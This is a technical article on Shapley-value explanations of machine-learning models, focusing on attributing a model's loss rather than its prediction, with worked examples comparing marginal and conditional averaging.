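# Shapley-value attribution of model error and its relation to local explanation methods

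## What a Shapley explanation of a prediction is

A Shapley explanation divides a number, usually a machine-learning model's prediction, among the model's inputs. The same method can divide the model's error, which bears on the practical question of which inputs were responsible for it. Both uses apply the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Dividing an error builds on the simpler case of dividing a prediction.

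Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, called features, and returns a number. For example, a hospital might have a model that forecasts how many minutes an operation will take from features such as the patient's age, the type of procedure and the operating room. The label $y$ is the correct answer for one example, in this case the time the operation actually took.

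A loss turns a prediction and a label into a number that measures how bad the prediction was. For quantities such as minutes, the usual choice is squared error, $(f(x) - y)^2$. For a model that outputs the probability $p$ of an event, the usual choice is log loss, which equals $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not. A forecast of 0.9 has a log loss of about 0.11 if the event happens and about 2.3 if it does not, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

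A local explanation describes what the model did on one example, such as one patient's operation. A global explanation covers a whole dataset and might rank the features by how much they matter across a year of operations.

### Dividing a total among features

Many local explanations take the form of a list of numbers, one for each feature, that add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave this family the name additive feature attribution. An additive attribution has a starting value $\phi_0$ and a number $\phi_i$ for each feature, with

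$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_d .$$

The starting value matters even for simple models. In a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, using $\beta_i x_i$ as feature $i$'s share compares the feature with zero, which may have no particular meaning. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equivalent models that code gender in opposite ways. For the same man, gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1. The average prediction is a less arbitrary starting point because it stays the same when a feature is recoded. A feature's prediction attribution is its Shapley share of the difference between one prediction and that average.

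The same total can be split among the features in any number of ways. The Shapley value is one of these splits, and it is computed from a game, which is a function $v$ that gives a number to every subset $S$ of the features. Chen and colleagues explain the idea with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees choose to work. If the owner knows the profit for every possible group of employees, the Shapley value gives a way to divide the profit of the full staff among them. In a model, the features take the place of the employees. The amount to divide is $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, where $D$ is the full set of features and $v(\varnothing)$ is the base value, the value when no feature is known.

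To find the share of feature $i$, put the features in some order, bring them in one at a time, and record how much $v$ changes when $i$ arrives. Then do the same for every other order and take the average:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $d!$ orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. The change in brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$.

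Many orders put the same features ahead of $i$, which allows a shorter sum over subsets. A set $S$ comes directly before $i$ in $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ of the orders: the members of $S$ can arrive in any sequence, then $i$ arrives, then the rest follow in any sequence. Grouping the orders this way gives

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

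With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single features that could precede $i$, and 1/3 for the pair. Each subset size therefore carries the same total weight. Computing the sum requires the values of all $2^d$ subsets, over a million for twenty features, which is why much of the literature is about computing it faster.

One reason to compute Shapley values, rather than simply remove each feature in turn, is that one-at-a-time removal can give no credit to features that together determine the result. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, show this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1. If either value is hidden, the other still guarantees a result of 1, so removing one at a time gives neither value any credit. The Shapley value also counts the case in which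 both are hidden. If 0 and 1 are equally likely in each place, the expected result is then 3/4, and whichever value is revealed first raises it to 1. Each value is revealed first in half of the orders, so each gets half of the 1/4 increase, or 1/8.

### The properties that single it out

The case for this particular average rests on a short list of properties, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$.
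- Symmetry: two features get equal attributions if they make the same marginal contribution to every subset that contains neither.
- Dummy: a feature that changes the value of no subset gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Monotonicity: if a feature's marginal contribution to every subset is at least as large in one game as in another, so is its attribution.

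The first four leave room for only one rule. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sketch the proof. Take a game that pays 1 if a certain team of features is all present, and 0 otherwise. Features outside the team get zero by the dummy property, and the members must split the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. Any game whose empty set has value zero is a weighted sum of such team games, so linearity fixes the answer for all of them. (Subtracting the base value from every subset brings any other game into this form without altering a single marginal contribution.)

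Young (1982) proved in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* that efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity alone also determine the same rule. This version has some appeal for people who explain models, because linearity is mostly a mathematical convenience, whereas a method that violates monotonicity can lower a feature's score after a change that made the model rely on it more. Lundberg and Lee call monotonicity "consistency".

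All five are statements about the game $v$. What they imply about the model $f$ depends on how one builds the game from it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the popular appeal to uniqueness leaves out this step.

### What it means for a feature to be missing

To treat a model as a game, we need $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, but the model requires a value for every feature. One could train a separate model on each subset, but ten features would require about a thousand models, and the result would describe all of those models as much as the original. One could also replace each missing feature with a fixed value, but this has the same problem as arbitrary zeros. The common practice is to fill in the missing features many times with different values and average the predictions. There are two main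 ways to choose these values.

Marginal averaging draws the missing values from a set of background data without regard to the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[ f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \big].$$

Here $x_S$ holds the known values of the example, and $X_{\bar S}$ holds the values of the missing features in a randomly chosen background example. Conditional averaging draws the missing values from their distribution given the known ones:

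$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \big].$$

Many papers call marginal averaging "interventional" and conditional averaging "observational". Suppose the hospital model is given a patient's age, which is four, but not the patient's weight. Marginal averaging uses the weights of all patients, including adults, while conditional averaging uses only the weights of four-year-olds. If the background data represent the population, both methods start from the average prediction when no features are known and end at $f(x)$ when all are known, so they divide the same total, but they divide it differently.

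Both kinds of averaging have drawbacks. Marginal averaging makes the model predict for patients unlike any in its training data, such as ninety-kilogram four-year-olds. Conditional averaging avoids such patients but needs a distribution for every subset of features. Those distributions are typically unknown, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is one of many attempts to estimate them. Conditional averaging also spreads credit among correlated features, whether or not the model uses them. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality without body mass index. Marginal averaging gave body mass index no credit. Conditional averaging gave it some, because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference.

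Whether that is a fault depends on what the explanation is for, and the same paper has one experiment favoring each kind of averaging. In the first, the researchers ranked each loan applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one after another. The model's predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the marginal attribution is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. The second experiment is more informative. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a sparse linear model, and checked how many of the 40 each ranking recovered. Conditional averaging did better, because a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. There is thus reason to prefer marginal averaging for learning about the model,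 though conditional averaging may be better for learning about the world behind the data.

### A two-feature example

As an example, the model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ has two independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The input to explain is $x = (1, -2)$, and its label is $y = 1$. The model predicts −1.

Because the features are independent, marginal and conditional averaging give the same result. A missing feature contributes its mean, which is 0. The game therefore has four values: $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = 1$, $v(\{2\}) = -2$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = -1$. The features can arrive in two orders.

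| Order of arrival | Change when $x_1$ arrives | Change when $x_2$ arrives |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | −1 − (−2) = 1 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| Average | +1 | −2 |

The prediction attributions are +1 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. They add up to −1, which is the prediction minus the base value of 0. The order of the features doesn't affect the attributions because the model only adds its features. For any linear model, marginal averaging gives $\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean. This formula gives the same two values here.

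Marginal and conditional averaging give the same attributions here because the features are independent. If the features were instead jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, marginal averaging would still give +1 and −2. Under conditional averaging, knowing that $x_1 = 1$ would raise the expected value of $x_2$ to 0.5, so $v(\{1\})$ would be 1.5, and $v(\{2\})$ would be −3 for the same reason. The attributions would become +1.75 and −2.75, which also add up to −1.

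These attributions do not depend on the label. They are +1 and −2 whether $y = 1$, which gives a squared error of 4, or $y = -1$, which gives 0. They explain how the model arrived at −1. Finding out which feature made the prediction worse requires a game whose values are losses.

### Where the method came from

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to put a number on the prospect of playing a game. He derived it from three axioms, one of which the modern list splits into efficiency and dummy. Its first uses on predictive models concerned accuracy over a whole dataset rather than single predictions. According to the chronology that Sundararajan and Najmi compiled, an early line of work divided a linear regression's goodness of fit among its variables by refitting the regression on different subsets of them.

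Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to individual predictions. Their 2009 version retrained the classifier for every subset of features. Their 2010 paper used a single classifier and averaged over the possible values of the missing features, treating all of them as equally likely. It also added a sampling method to avoid evaluating every subset. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods share the additive form and that, once the game is fixed, only Shapley values within that form satisfy their three conditions, which include consistency. They named their version SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. They defined it with conditional averaging but suggested marginal averaging as a practical approximation. Some of the later confusion between the two comes from that choice.

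Loss attribution came into practical use with TreeExplainer, introduced by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) in *Explainable AI for Trees*. TreeExplainer quickly computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees, which make predictions through a sequence of splits on feature values. One variant of the algorithm can attribute the loss as well as the prediction. The researchers tested it on a model that predicts the length of hospital procedures. They trained the model on one year of records, ran it on the next three as if it were in service, and divided its squared error among the features to see which ones were increasing the error.

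## Explaining the loss instead of the prediction

TreeExplainer could divide the hospital model's squared error because the Shapley value works on any game, whatever its numbers measure. Moving from the prediction to the loss requires the label and a decision about whether to compute the loss before or after averaging over the missing features.

### The loss game

For an example with features $x$ and label $y$, let $\ell(\hat y, y)$ be the loss from predicting $\hat y$. As before, the game reveals the features one at a time, but it now holds the label fixed and records the change in the loss at each step. A feature's loss attribution is the change in the loss when that feature is revealed, averaged over all orders.

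The loss attributions add up, by efficiency, to $\ell(f(x), y)$ minus the base value, which is the loss before any feature is known. Unlike the average prediction, this base value depends on the label. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.2 on average, using the log loss of that average as the base value gives $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ for examples where the event happened and $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ for the others.

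In SHAP, the software package that includes TreeExplainer, the base value of a loss explanation is therefore a function of the label. SHAP's *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*, a short demonstration, trains a tree-based classifier on census records and explains its log loss for ten people. For each person, the attributions plus the base value match the log loss to within about a millionth. (Confusingly, SHAP's reference documentation describes this option as explaining the natural logarithm of the loss. The demonstration shows that it explains the log loss itself.)

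The changing base value makes it harder to compare examples with different labels. In the case above, the features can lower the loss by as much as 1.61 if the event happened, but by at most 0.22 if it did not. A feature may therefore seem to help more on the first group only because that group started with a higher loss.

A feature with a negative loss attribution lowered the loss on this example, and one with a positive attribution raised it. Some papers use the opposite sign. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, negates the loss so that informative features get higher scores.

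Other methods use the label differently, which changes what the attributions measure. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) makes the label a player alongside the features. In its example, a model predicts whether a patient is short of breath, and the actual outcome gets a share of the classification error. The base value is then the same for every example, but the features no longer account for the whole change in loss. *Explaining by Removing* also describes methods that replace the label with the model's prediction from all the features. Those methods find the features that are enough to reproduce the prediction, whether or not it is right.

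### Loss of the average prediction and average of the losses

After filling in the missing features many times, one can average the predictions and take the loss of the result, or take the loss each time and average the losses. With marginal averaging, the two games are

$$L(S) = \ell\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],\, y\big) \qquad \text{(loss of the average prediction)},$$

$$A(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x_S, X_{\bar S}),\, y)\big] \qquad \text{(average of the losses)}.$$

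Both also have a version with conditional averaging.

The loss of the average prediction comes from SAGE, a method for measuring how much each feature matters over a whole dataset. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines SAGE with conditional averaging and approximates it with marginal averaging in practice. Both versions average the predictions before taking the loss. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) likewise takes the loss of the prediction made from the known features.

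SHAP's loss explanations use the average of the losses because the algorithm Lundberg and colleagues built for them compares the explained example with one background example at a time and averages the resulting attributions. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) show in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that the attributions from one such comparison add up to the output for the explained example minus the output for the background example. If the output is the loss, the total for a background example $b$ is $\ell(f(x), y) - \ell(f(b), y)$, where $y$ is the label of the explained example in both terms. Averaging over the background data makes the base value the average of $\ell(f(b), y)$, which is $A(\varnothing)$.

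The literature does not always distinguish the loss of the average prediction from the quantity the software computes. *Explaining by Removing* calls the method of Lundberg and colleagues LossSHAP and defines it as the loss of the average prediction, but the software gives different numbers from that definition.

For most common losses, the direction of the difference is predictable. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Squared error and log loss are both convex functions of the prediction. Jensen's inequality says that for a convex function $g$ and a random quantity $Z$,

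$$g(\mathbb{E}[Z]) \le \mathbb{E}[g(Z)].$$

Let $Z$ be the prediction with the missing features filled in at random, and let $g$ be the loss for the fixed label. Then $L(S) \le A(S)$ for every subset $S$, where $A(S)$ is the average of the losses. When all the features are known, both games equal $\ell(f(x), y)$ because there is nothing to fill in.

The two games therefore end at the same loss but can start from different base values. The game that averages the losses starts at least as high, so its attributions sum to an equal or lower total, which makes the features as a group look at least as helpful.

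The average loss over the background data can be much higher than the loss of the average prediction. Suppose the background data consist of two examples, for which a model predicts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the event happened in the example to be explained. The average prediction is 0.5, which has a log loss of about 0.69. The two predictions have log losses of about 0.11 and 2.30, which average about 1.20. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident background predictions in the wrong direction can account for most of the base value.

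Two forecasters who each know only some of the features can illustrate the difference. The first considers all the values the missing features might take and reports the average prediction. The second picks values at random, treats them as true, and reports the resulting prediction. The first forecaster's loss is the loss of the average prediction, while the second's expected loss is the average of the losses. Learning a feature has an added benefit for the second forecaster, who then has fewer values to guess.

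Averaging the predictions before computing the loss seems to model missing information better than averaging the losses. Covert and colleagues argue that, with conditional averaging, no prediction from the known features is closer to the full model than the average prediction. If the full model is the best possible under squared error or log loss, the average prediction is also the best possible for the known features. They warn that a less faithful substitute could exaggerate how much performance suffers when features are missing. Averaging the losses is useful mainly for practical reasons, because the average splits into comparisons with single background examples, which fast algorithms can exploit.

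### The two-feature example with squared error

In the earlier example, the model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ predicts −1 for the input $(1, -2)$, whose label is 1.

For the loss of the average prediction, each missing feature contributes its mean of 0, and the loss is the squared distance from the label. The average of the losses follows from a standard identity for squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Z - y)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[Z] - y)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(Z).$$

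With squared loss, the average loss over the filled-in predictions equals the loss of their average plus their variance. The features are independent, so each missing feature adds its own variance of 1.

| Known features | Average prediction | Loss of the average prediction | Variance from missing features | Average of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (0 − 1)² = 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 1 | 1 |
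| $x_2$ | −2 | (−2 − 1)² = 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Both | −1 | (−1 − 1)² = 4 | 0 | 4 |

For the loss of the average prediction, the two orders of arrival give these changes:

| Order of arrival | Change when $x_1$ arrives | Change when $x_2$ arrives |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 0 − 1 = −1 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 4 − 9 = −5 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Average | −3 | +6 |

For the average of the losses, they give:

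| Order of arrival | Change when $x_1$ arrives | Change when $x_2$ arrives |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1 − 3 = −2 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 4 − 10 = −6 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Average | −4 | +5 |

The attributions add up to 3 in one case and 1 in the other, which are the final loss of 4 minus the base values of 1 and 3. Under both definitions, $x_1$ lowered the loss and $x_2$ raised it, because $x_1$ moved the prediction up toward the label and $x_2$ moved it down and away.

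Each feature's attribution is 1 lower under the average of the losses than under the loss of the average prediction. The average of the losses is the sum of two games, the loss of the average prediction and the variance. Shapley values are linear, so each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two games. The variance starts at 2 and falls by 1 when each feature becomes known, in either order, so each feature's attribution from the variance is −1.

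This adjustment can change the sign of a feature's attribution. If the label were −0.75, $x_1$ would get +0.5 from the loss of the average prediction and −0.5 from the average of the losses, so an analyst could conclude that the feature hurt or helped depending on the definition used.

Even when the definitions agree, a positive loss attribution on one example is weak evidence against a feature. Suppose the labels equal $x_1 + x_2$ plus random noise with mean zero. The model is then the best possible one, and $x_2$ is as useful as $x_1$. The noise on this example was +2, which made the decrease from $x_2$ look like a mistake. Only a pattern over many examples could show that a feature is a problem.

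### Why the sign of a prediction attribution is not enough

The prediction attributions, +1 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$, show which way each feature moved the prediction, but whether that reduced the loss depends on the label. If the label is −1 instead of 1, the loss of the average prediction is 1, 4, 1 and 0 for the same four subsets.

| Order of arrival | Change when $x_1$ arrives | Change when $x_2$ arrives |
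|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Average | +1 | −2 |

Now $x_1$ hurt and $x_2$ helped, although only the label has changed. (The average of the losses again gives values lower by 1: 0 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$.)

It is a coincidence that these loss attributions equal the prediction attributions. If every feature moves the average prediction by a fixed amount $\phi_i$, whatever the order, its loss attribution under squared error and the loss of the average prediction is

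$$\phi_i \times \big[(\phi_0 - y) + (f(x) - y)\big],$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average prediction. To see why, let $e$ be the error just before feature $i$ arrives. Its arrival changes the squared error by $(e + \phi_i)^2 - e^2 = \phi_i(2e + \phi_i)$. Averaging this over an order and its reverse replaces $2e + \phi_i$ with the starting error plus the final error. In the example, that sum is −1 − 2 = −3 when the label is 1, and 1 + 0 = 1 when the label is −1.

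For such a model, the loss attributions on one example are the prediction attributions multiplied by a common number. The label determines the size and sign of that number but doesn't change the ranking of the features by absolute attribution. This shortcut fails when features interact. Lundberg and colleagues note that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for a non-linear transformation of a model's output, such as a loss.

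Explaining the signed error, $f(x) - y$, instead of the prediction does not help either. The label is a constant, so it cancels out of every marginal contribution, and the attributions remain +1 and −2. The label affects the attributions of a loss such as squared error only because that loss is nonlinear in the prediction.

Prediction attributions don't always reveal the causes of a model's errors. *Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI* (2024) examines models that estimate soil properties from images with many wavelength bands. It compares the prediction attributions for the worst overestimates, the worst underestimates and the best predictions. The same features appeared in all three groups, though in different orders, which made it hard to identify the ones responsible for the errors.

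Chen, Lundberg and Lee compared the two kinds of attribution using a model that predicts deaths from US health survey data. In some of the test data, they changed the units of body weight from kilograms to pounds but left the model unchanged. Higher weight lowered the model's predictions of death, so the inflated values made those predictions too low. Among people who died, this produced unusually high loss attributions for weight, which exposed the fault. Among survivors, it made correct predictions more confident, and the loss attributions did not clearly reveal the fault. The prediction attributions kept roughly their usual shape, and the researchers thought the problem might be hard to spot in them without marking which survey years had the changed units.

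They also tested whether each kind of attribution could find the features that were hurting the model. Hiding the features with positive loss attributions lowered the average loss. Hiding features by their prediction attributions raised it, whether they chose positive or negative ones. This supports the claim that the two kinds of attribution measure different things, though the comparison favors loss attributions because only they use the labels. The result does not show that hiding the same features would improve predictions for new patients, whose labels are not yet available.

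### Residual models and Data Shapley

Two other kinds of method go by names like "error attribution". One trains a second model to predict the first model's errors, or residuals, and then explains the second model. *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (2024), for example, trains a classifier to predict when a forecasting model will make a large error on a time series. Shapley values for the classifier show that it predicts fewer large errors on series with a strong linear trend. *Explainable AI by BAPC* (2021) also trains a model on residuals, but explains that model by how it changes the parameters of a simpler model, not with Shapley values. These methods can describe the kinds of cases where a model tends to fail, and the second model can flag a new case before its label is available. However, they explain the second model, which may rely on features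 the first never used. If the hospital model ignored the surgeon's experience, a residual model might still give that feature much of the credit for predicting errors, even though the feature's loss attribution would be zero with marginal averaging.

The other kind, often called Data Shapley, divides a model's performance among its training examples instead of its features. The value of a set of examples is how well a model performs after training on only those examples. *Shapley Based Residual Decomposition for Instance Analysis* (2023) applies the idea to individual errors, splitting the residual for one example into contributions from each training example. This requires training the model many times, which is often impractical for large datasets or models that are slow to train. If an operation ran longer than the hospital model predicted, a method of this kind might trace the error to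 past operations with wrongly recorded times, while a loss attribution might trace it to the operating room entered for the patient.

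## Which Shapley properties hold for the loss

The Shapley axioms hold for any game, including a loss game, so loss attributions satisfy every axiom listed earlier. But some of the axioms, most of all monotonicity and linearity, imply different things about the model when the game is a loss.

### Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and monotonicity

Efficiency requires the loss attributions to sum to the loss minus the base value. That total includes error no model could avoid. If an operation runs long because of a power cut, the attributions still divide the resulting loss among the features. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question whether importance should add up, since interacting features have no obvious separate shares.

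Symmetry gives two features equal loss attributions if revealing either one changes the loss by the same amount, whatever else is known. This can happen even when the features move the prediction in opposite directions. For the model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ from the earlier example, with the input $(1, -1)$ and the label 0, the prediction attributions are +1 and −1. The loss of the average prediction is 0 with no features known, 1 with either feature alone and 0 with both, so both loss attributions are 0.

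Two features can get different attributions even when the model treats them alike. For example, if a model adds two features that both equal 2, their attributions differ when the features have different averages. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) reply in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the value farther from its average should get more of the credit, because it did more to move the prediction away from the average. Their reply seems right, and it applies equally to a loss measured from a base value.

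The dummy property gives zero to a feature if adding it never changes the loss. A feature that the model ignores therefore always gets zero under marginal averaging, but under conditional averaging it can get credit if it is correlated with other features. Under either kind of averaging, a zero on one example doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. In the example with the label 0, the model uses both features, but each gets zero because it raises the loss by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second.

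Monotonicity changes its meaning more, because a feature's contribution is now a change in error. As a model relies more on a feature, the error can first fall and then rise. Suppose $f(x) = \beta x_1$, the mean of $x_1$ is 0, and both $x_1$ and the label equal 1. The prediction attribution is $\beta$, but the loss attribution is $(\beta - 1)^2 - 1$. As $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, the loss attribution goes from 0 to −1, 0 and +3. Monotonicity still guarantees that if a feature raises the error at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are known, its loss attribution is at least as high in the first model.

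### Linear in the game but not in the model

The average of several loss games is also a game, in which the value of each subset of features is its average loss over the examples. By linearity, a feature's Shapley value in that game is the average of its loss attributions on the individual examples. Covert and colleagues use this to show that a SAGE value is an average of loss attributions with the sign reversed. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a classifier's log loss defines a game on each of two datasets. The Shapley values for the pooled data are the sums of the values for the separate datasets. An analyst can therefore average loss attributions over a month of operations, or over one operating room, and the features' averages will sum to the group's average loss minus its average base value.

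Prediction attributions are also linear in the model. Averaging two models also averages their prediction attributions, provided that both use the same features and the same method of filling in missing ones. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) points out that one can therefore explain an ensemble, a model that combines the outputs of several others, by combining the explanations of its members.

Loss attributions do not have this property. The model $x_1 + x_2$ is the average of the models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$. The table gives the attributions for all three at the earlier input $(1, -2)$ with label 1, using independent features of mean 0 and the loss of the average prediction.

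| Model | Prediction attributions | Loss with none, $x_1$, $x_2$, both known | Loss attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | +2 and 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 and 0 |
| $2x_2$ | 0 and −4 | 1, 1, 25, 25 | 0 and +24 |
| Mean of the attributions above | +1 and −2 | | 0 and +12 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | +1 and −2 | 1, 0, 9, 4 | −3 and +6 |

Averaging the attributions of several models gives the attributions of the averaged model when the attributions are for the prediction, but not when they are for the loss. In the model $2x_1$, the first feature moves the prediction from 0 to 2, which is no closer to the label. In the averaged model, it raises the prediction by only 1, which brings it closer.

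For squared error, the size of the discrepancy follows from an identity. If the two models predict $p$ and $q$, then

$$\Big(\frac{p+q}{2} - y\Big)^2 = \frac{(p-y)^2 + (q-y)^2}{2} - \frac{(p-q)^2}{4}.$$

The last term measures how far the models disagree. It defines its own game, with attributions of +3 and +6 in this example. Subtracting them from 0 and +12 gives the correct −3 and +6. The loss attributions of an ensemble therefore depend on how its members' errors offset one another, which explanations of the separate members do not show. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, so averaging the trees' prediction attributions gives the forest's prediction attributions, but averaging their loss attributions does not give the forest's loss attributions.

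Sundararajan and Najmi report that conditional averaging breaks linearity in the model even for predictions. Their example adds a model that uses only $y$ to a model that uses only $x$, where $x$ and $y$ are correlated features. Feature $y$ gets 22.5 in the model that uses it and 0 in the other, but about 13.25 in their sum. The totals differ because they explain each separate model with only the feature it uses. With both features in both explanations, $y$ gets 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25. The example is therefore better evidence that attributions under conditional averaging depend on which features one includes than that they break linearity.

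### Uniqueness holds for one game at a time

The uniqueness theorem applies once a game has been chosen, and each game has its own Shapley values. For the loss on a single example, there are at least four games to choose from, since one can use marginal or conditional averaging and can compute the loss before or after averaging.

Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result is no reason to prefer one explanation method, because the different games give very different results. They illustrate this with a linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to data on 442 patients. The model uses three of the ten features, but conditional averaging gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

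Some of that result comes from how the researchers estimated the conditional averages. They averaged the predictions for the training examples that matched the known features exactly. With continuous measurements, a patient's value may match nobody else's, so revealing any one feature leaves only that patient. The first feature revealed then gets all the credit, and averaging over all the orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. The same would happen with a loss. Matching on similar values avoids this, but they found no clear rule for how similar the values should be.

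Their alternative takes missing values from one chosen baseline example. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies a longer list of properties, stated for the model rather than the game. The proof also covers a loss if the function being explained is the loss with the label held fixed. With a single baseline there is nothing to average, so the two definitions of the loss game coincide. Linearity then applies to sums of losses, not sums of models. The explanation still depends on which patient is chosen as the baseline.

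They also found a mistake in an earlier uniqueness argument by Lundberg and Lee, who had claimed that their three conditions made symmetry unnecessary. Symmetry is needed to rule out a method that always reveals the features in one fixed order. Such a method meets all three conditions, yet for a product of three features it can give nearly all the credit to the last.

Chen and colleagues reply that each game answers a different question, so the choice between them should depend on the purpose of the explanation. This is a good defense of Shapley values, but it also implies that the axioms cannot settle which game to use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of game as a source of controversy, and Sarpong and Commey think it is often the most consequential decision in a Shapley explanation.

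Even with the game fixed, its unique Shapley values may not be informative. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model that multiplies independent features with mean zero. The average prediction stays at zero until the last feature is added, so all the features get equal attributions, even if one value is 10 and another is 0.1. The loss of the average prediction also stays constant until then, so the loss attributions are equal too.

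### A duplicated feature

A simple case shows how much the choice of averaging matters. Suppose $X_1$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and both the label $Y$ and a second feature $X_2$ equal $X_1$. The model is $f(x) = x_1$, so it predicts perfectly and ignores $X_2$. The table gives the expected squared error of the average prediction.

| Known features | Conditional averaging | Marginal averaging |
|---|---|---|
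| None | 1 | 1 |
| $X_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

With conditional averaging, either feature reveals the value of the other, so whichever is added first removes all the error, and each has a SAGE value of 1/2. With marginal averaging, knowing $X_2$ does not help to fill in $X_1$, so $X_1$ gets 1 and $X_2$ gets 0. The total is the same under both kinds of averaging. The average of the losses starts from an expected loss of 2, which doubles all these values.

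Janzing and colleagues use the same case for predictions, with features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both features equal 1, the prediction is 1/2 above average. Conditional averaging attributes 1/4 to each feature, while marginal averaging attributes the full 1/2 to the feature the model uses and none to its copy. They consider the conditional result wrong because changing the copy would never change the output.

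The comparison depends on which model training happens to produce. The three models below make the same perfect predictions on all real data, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal there.

| Model | SAGE values, conditional averaging | SAGE values, marginal averaging |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2 and −1 |

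Marginal averaging can distinguish these models, while conditional averaging cannot. In the last row, however, marginal averaging attributes an increase in error to $X_2$ even though the model never makes an error. This increase comes entirely from inputs in which the copy differs from the original.

### Faithful to the model or to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal averaging on causal grounds. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as a patient's weight, from the number entered into the model. The entered numbers cause the model's output, however the real features affect one another. To measure the effect of one input, one should therefore set it and draw the others from their usual joint distribution, which gives the marginal average. Conditional averaging also changes the likely values of the other inputs, so it mixes their effects with that of the input being measured.

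The argument also applies to a loss. Marginal averaging describes how the hospital model's error would change if the model received different inputs for the same operation. Changing an entry in the computer does not change how long the operation took, so it makes sense to hold the label fixed. Marginal averaging therefore suits a search for faulty inputs.

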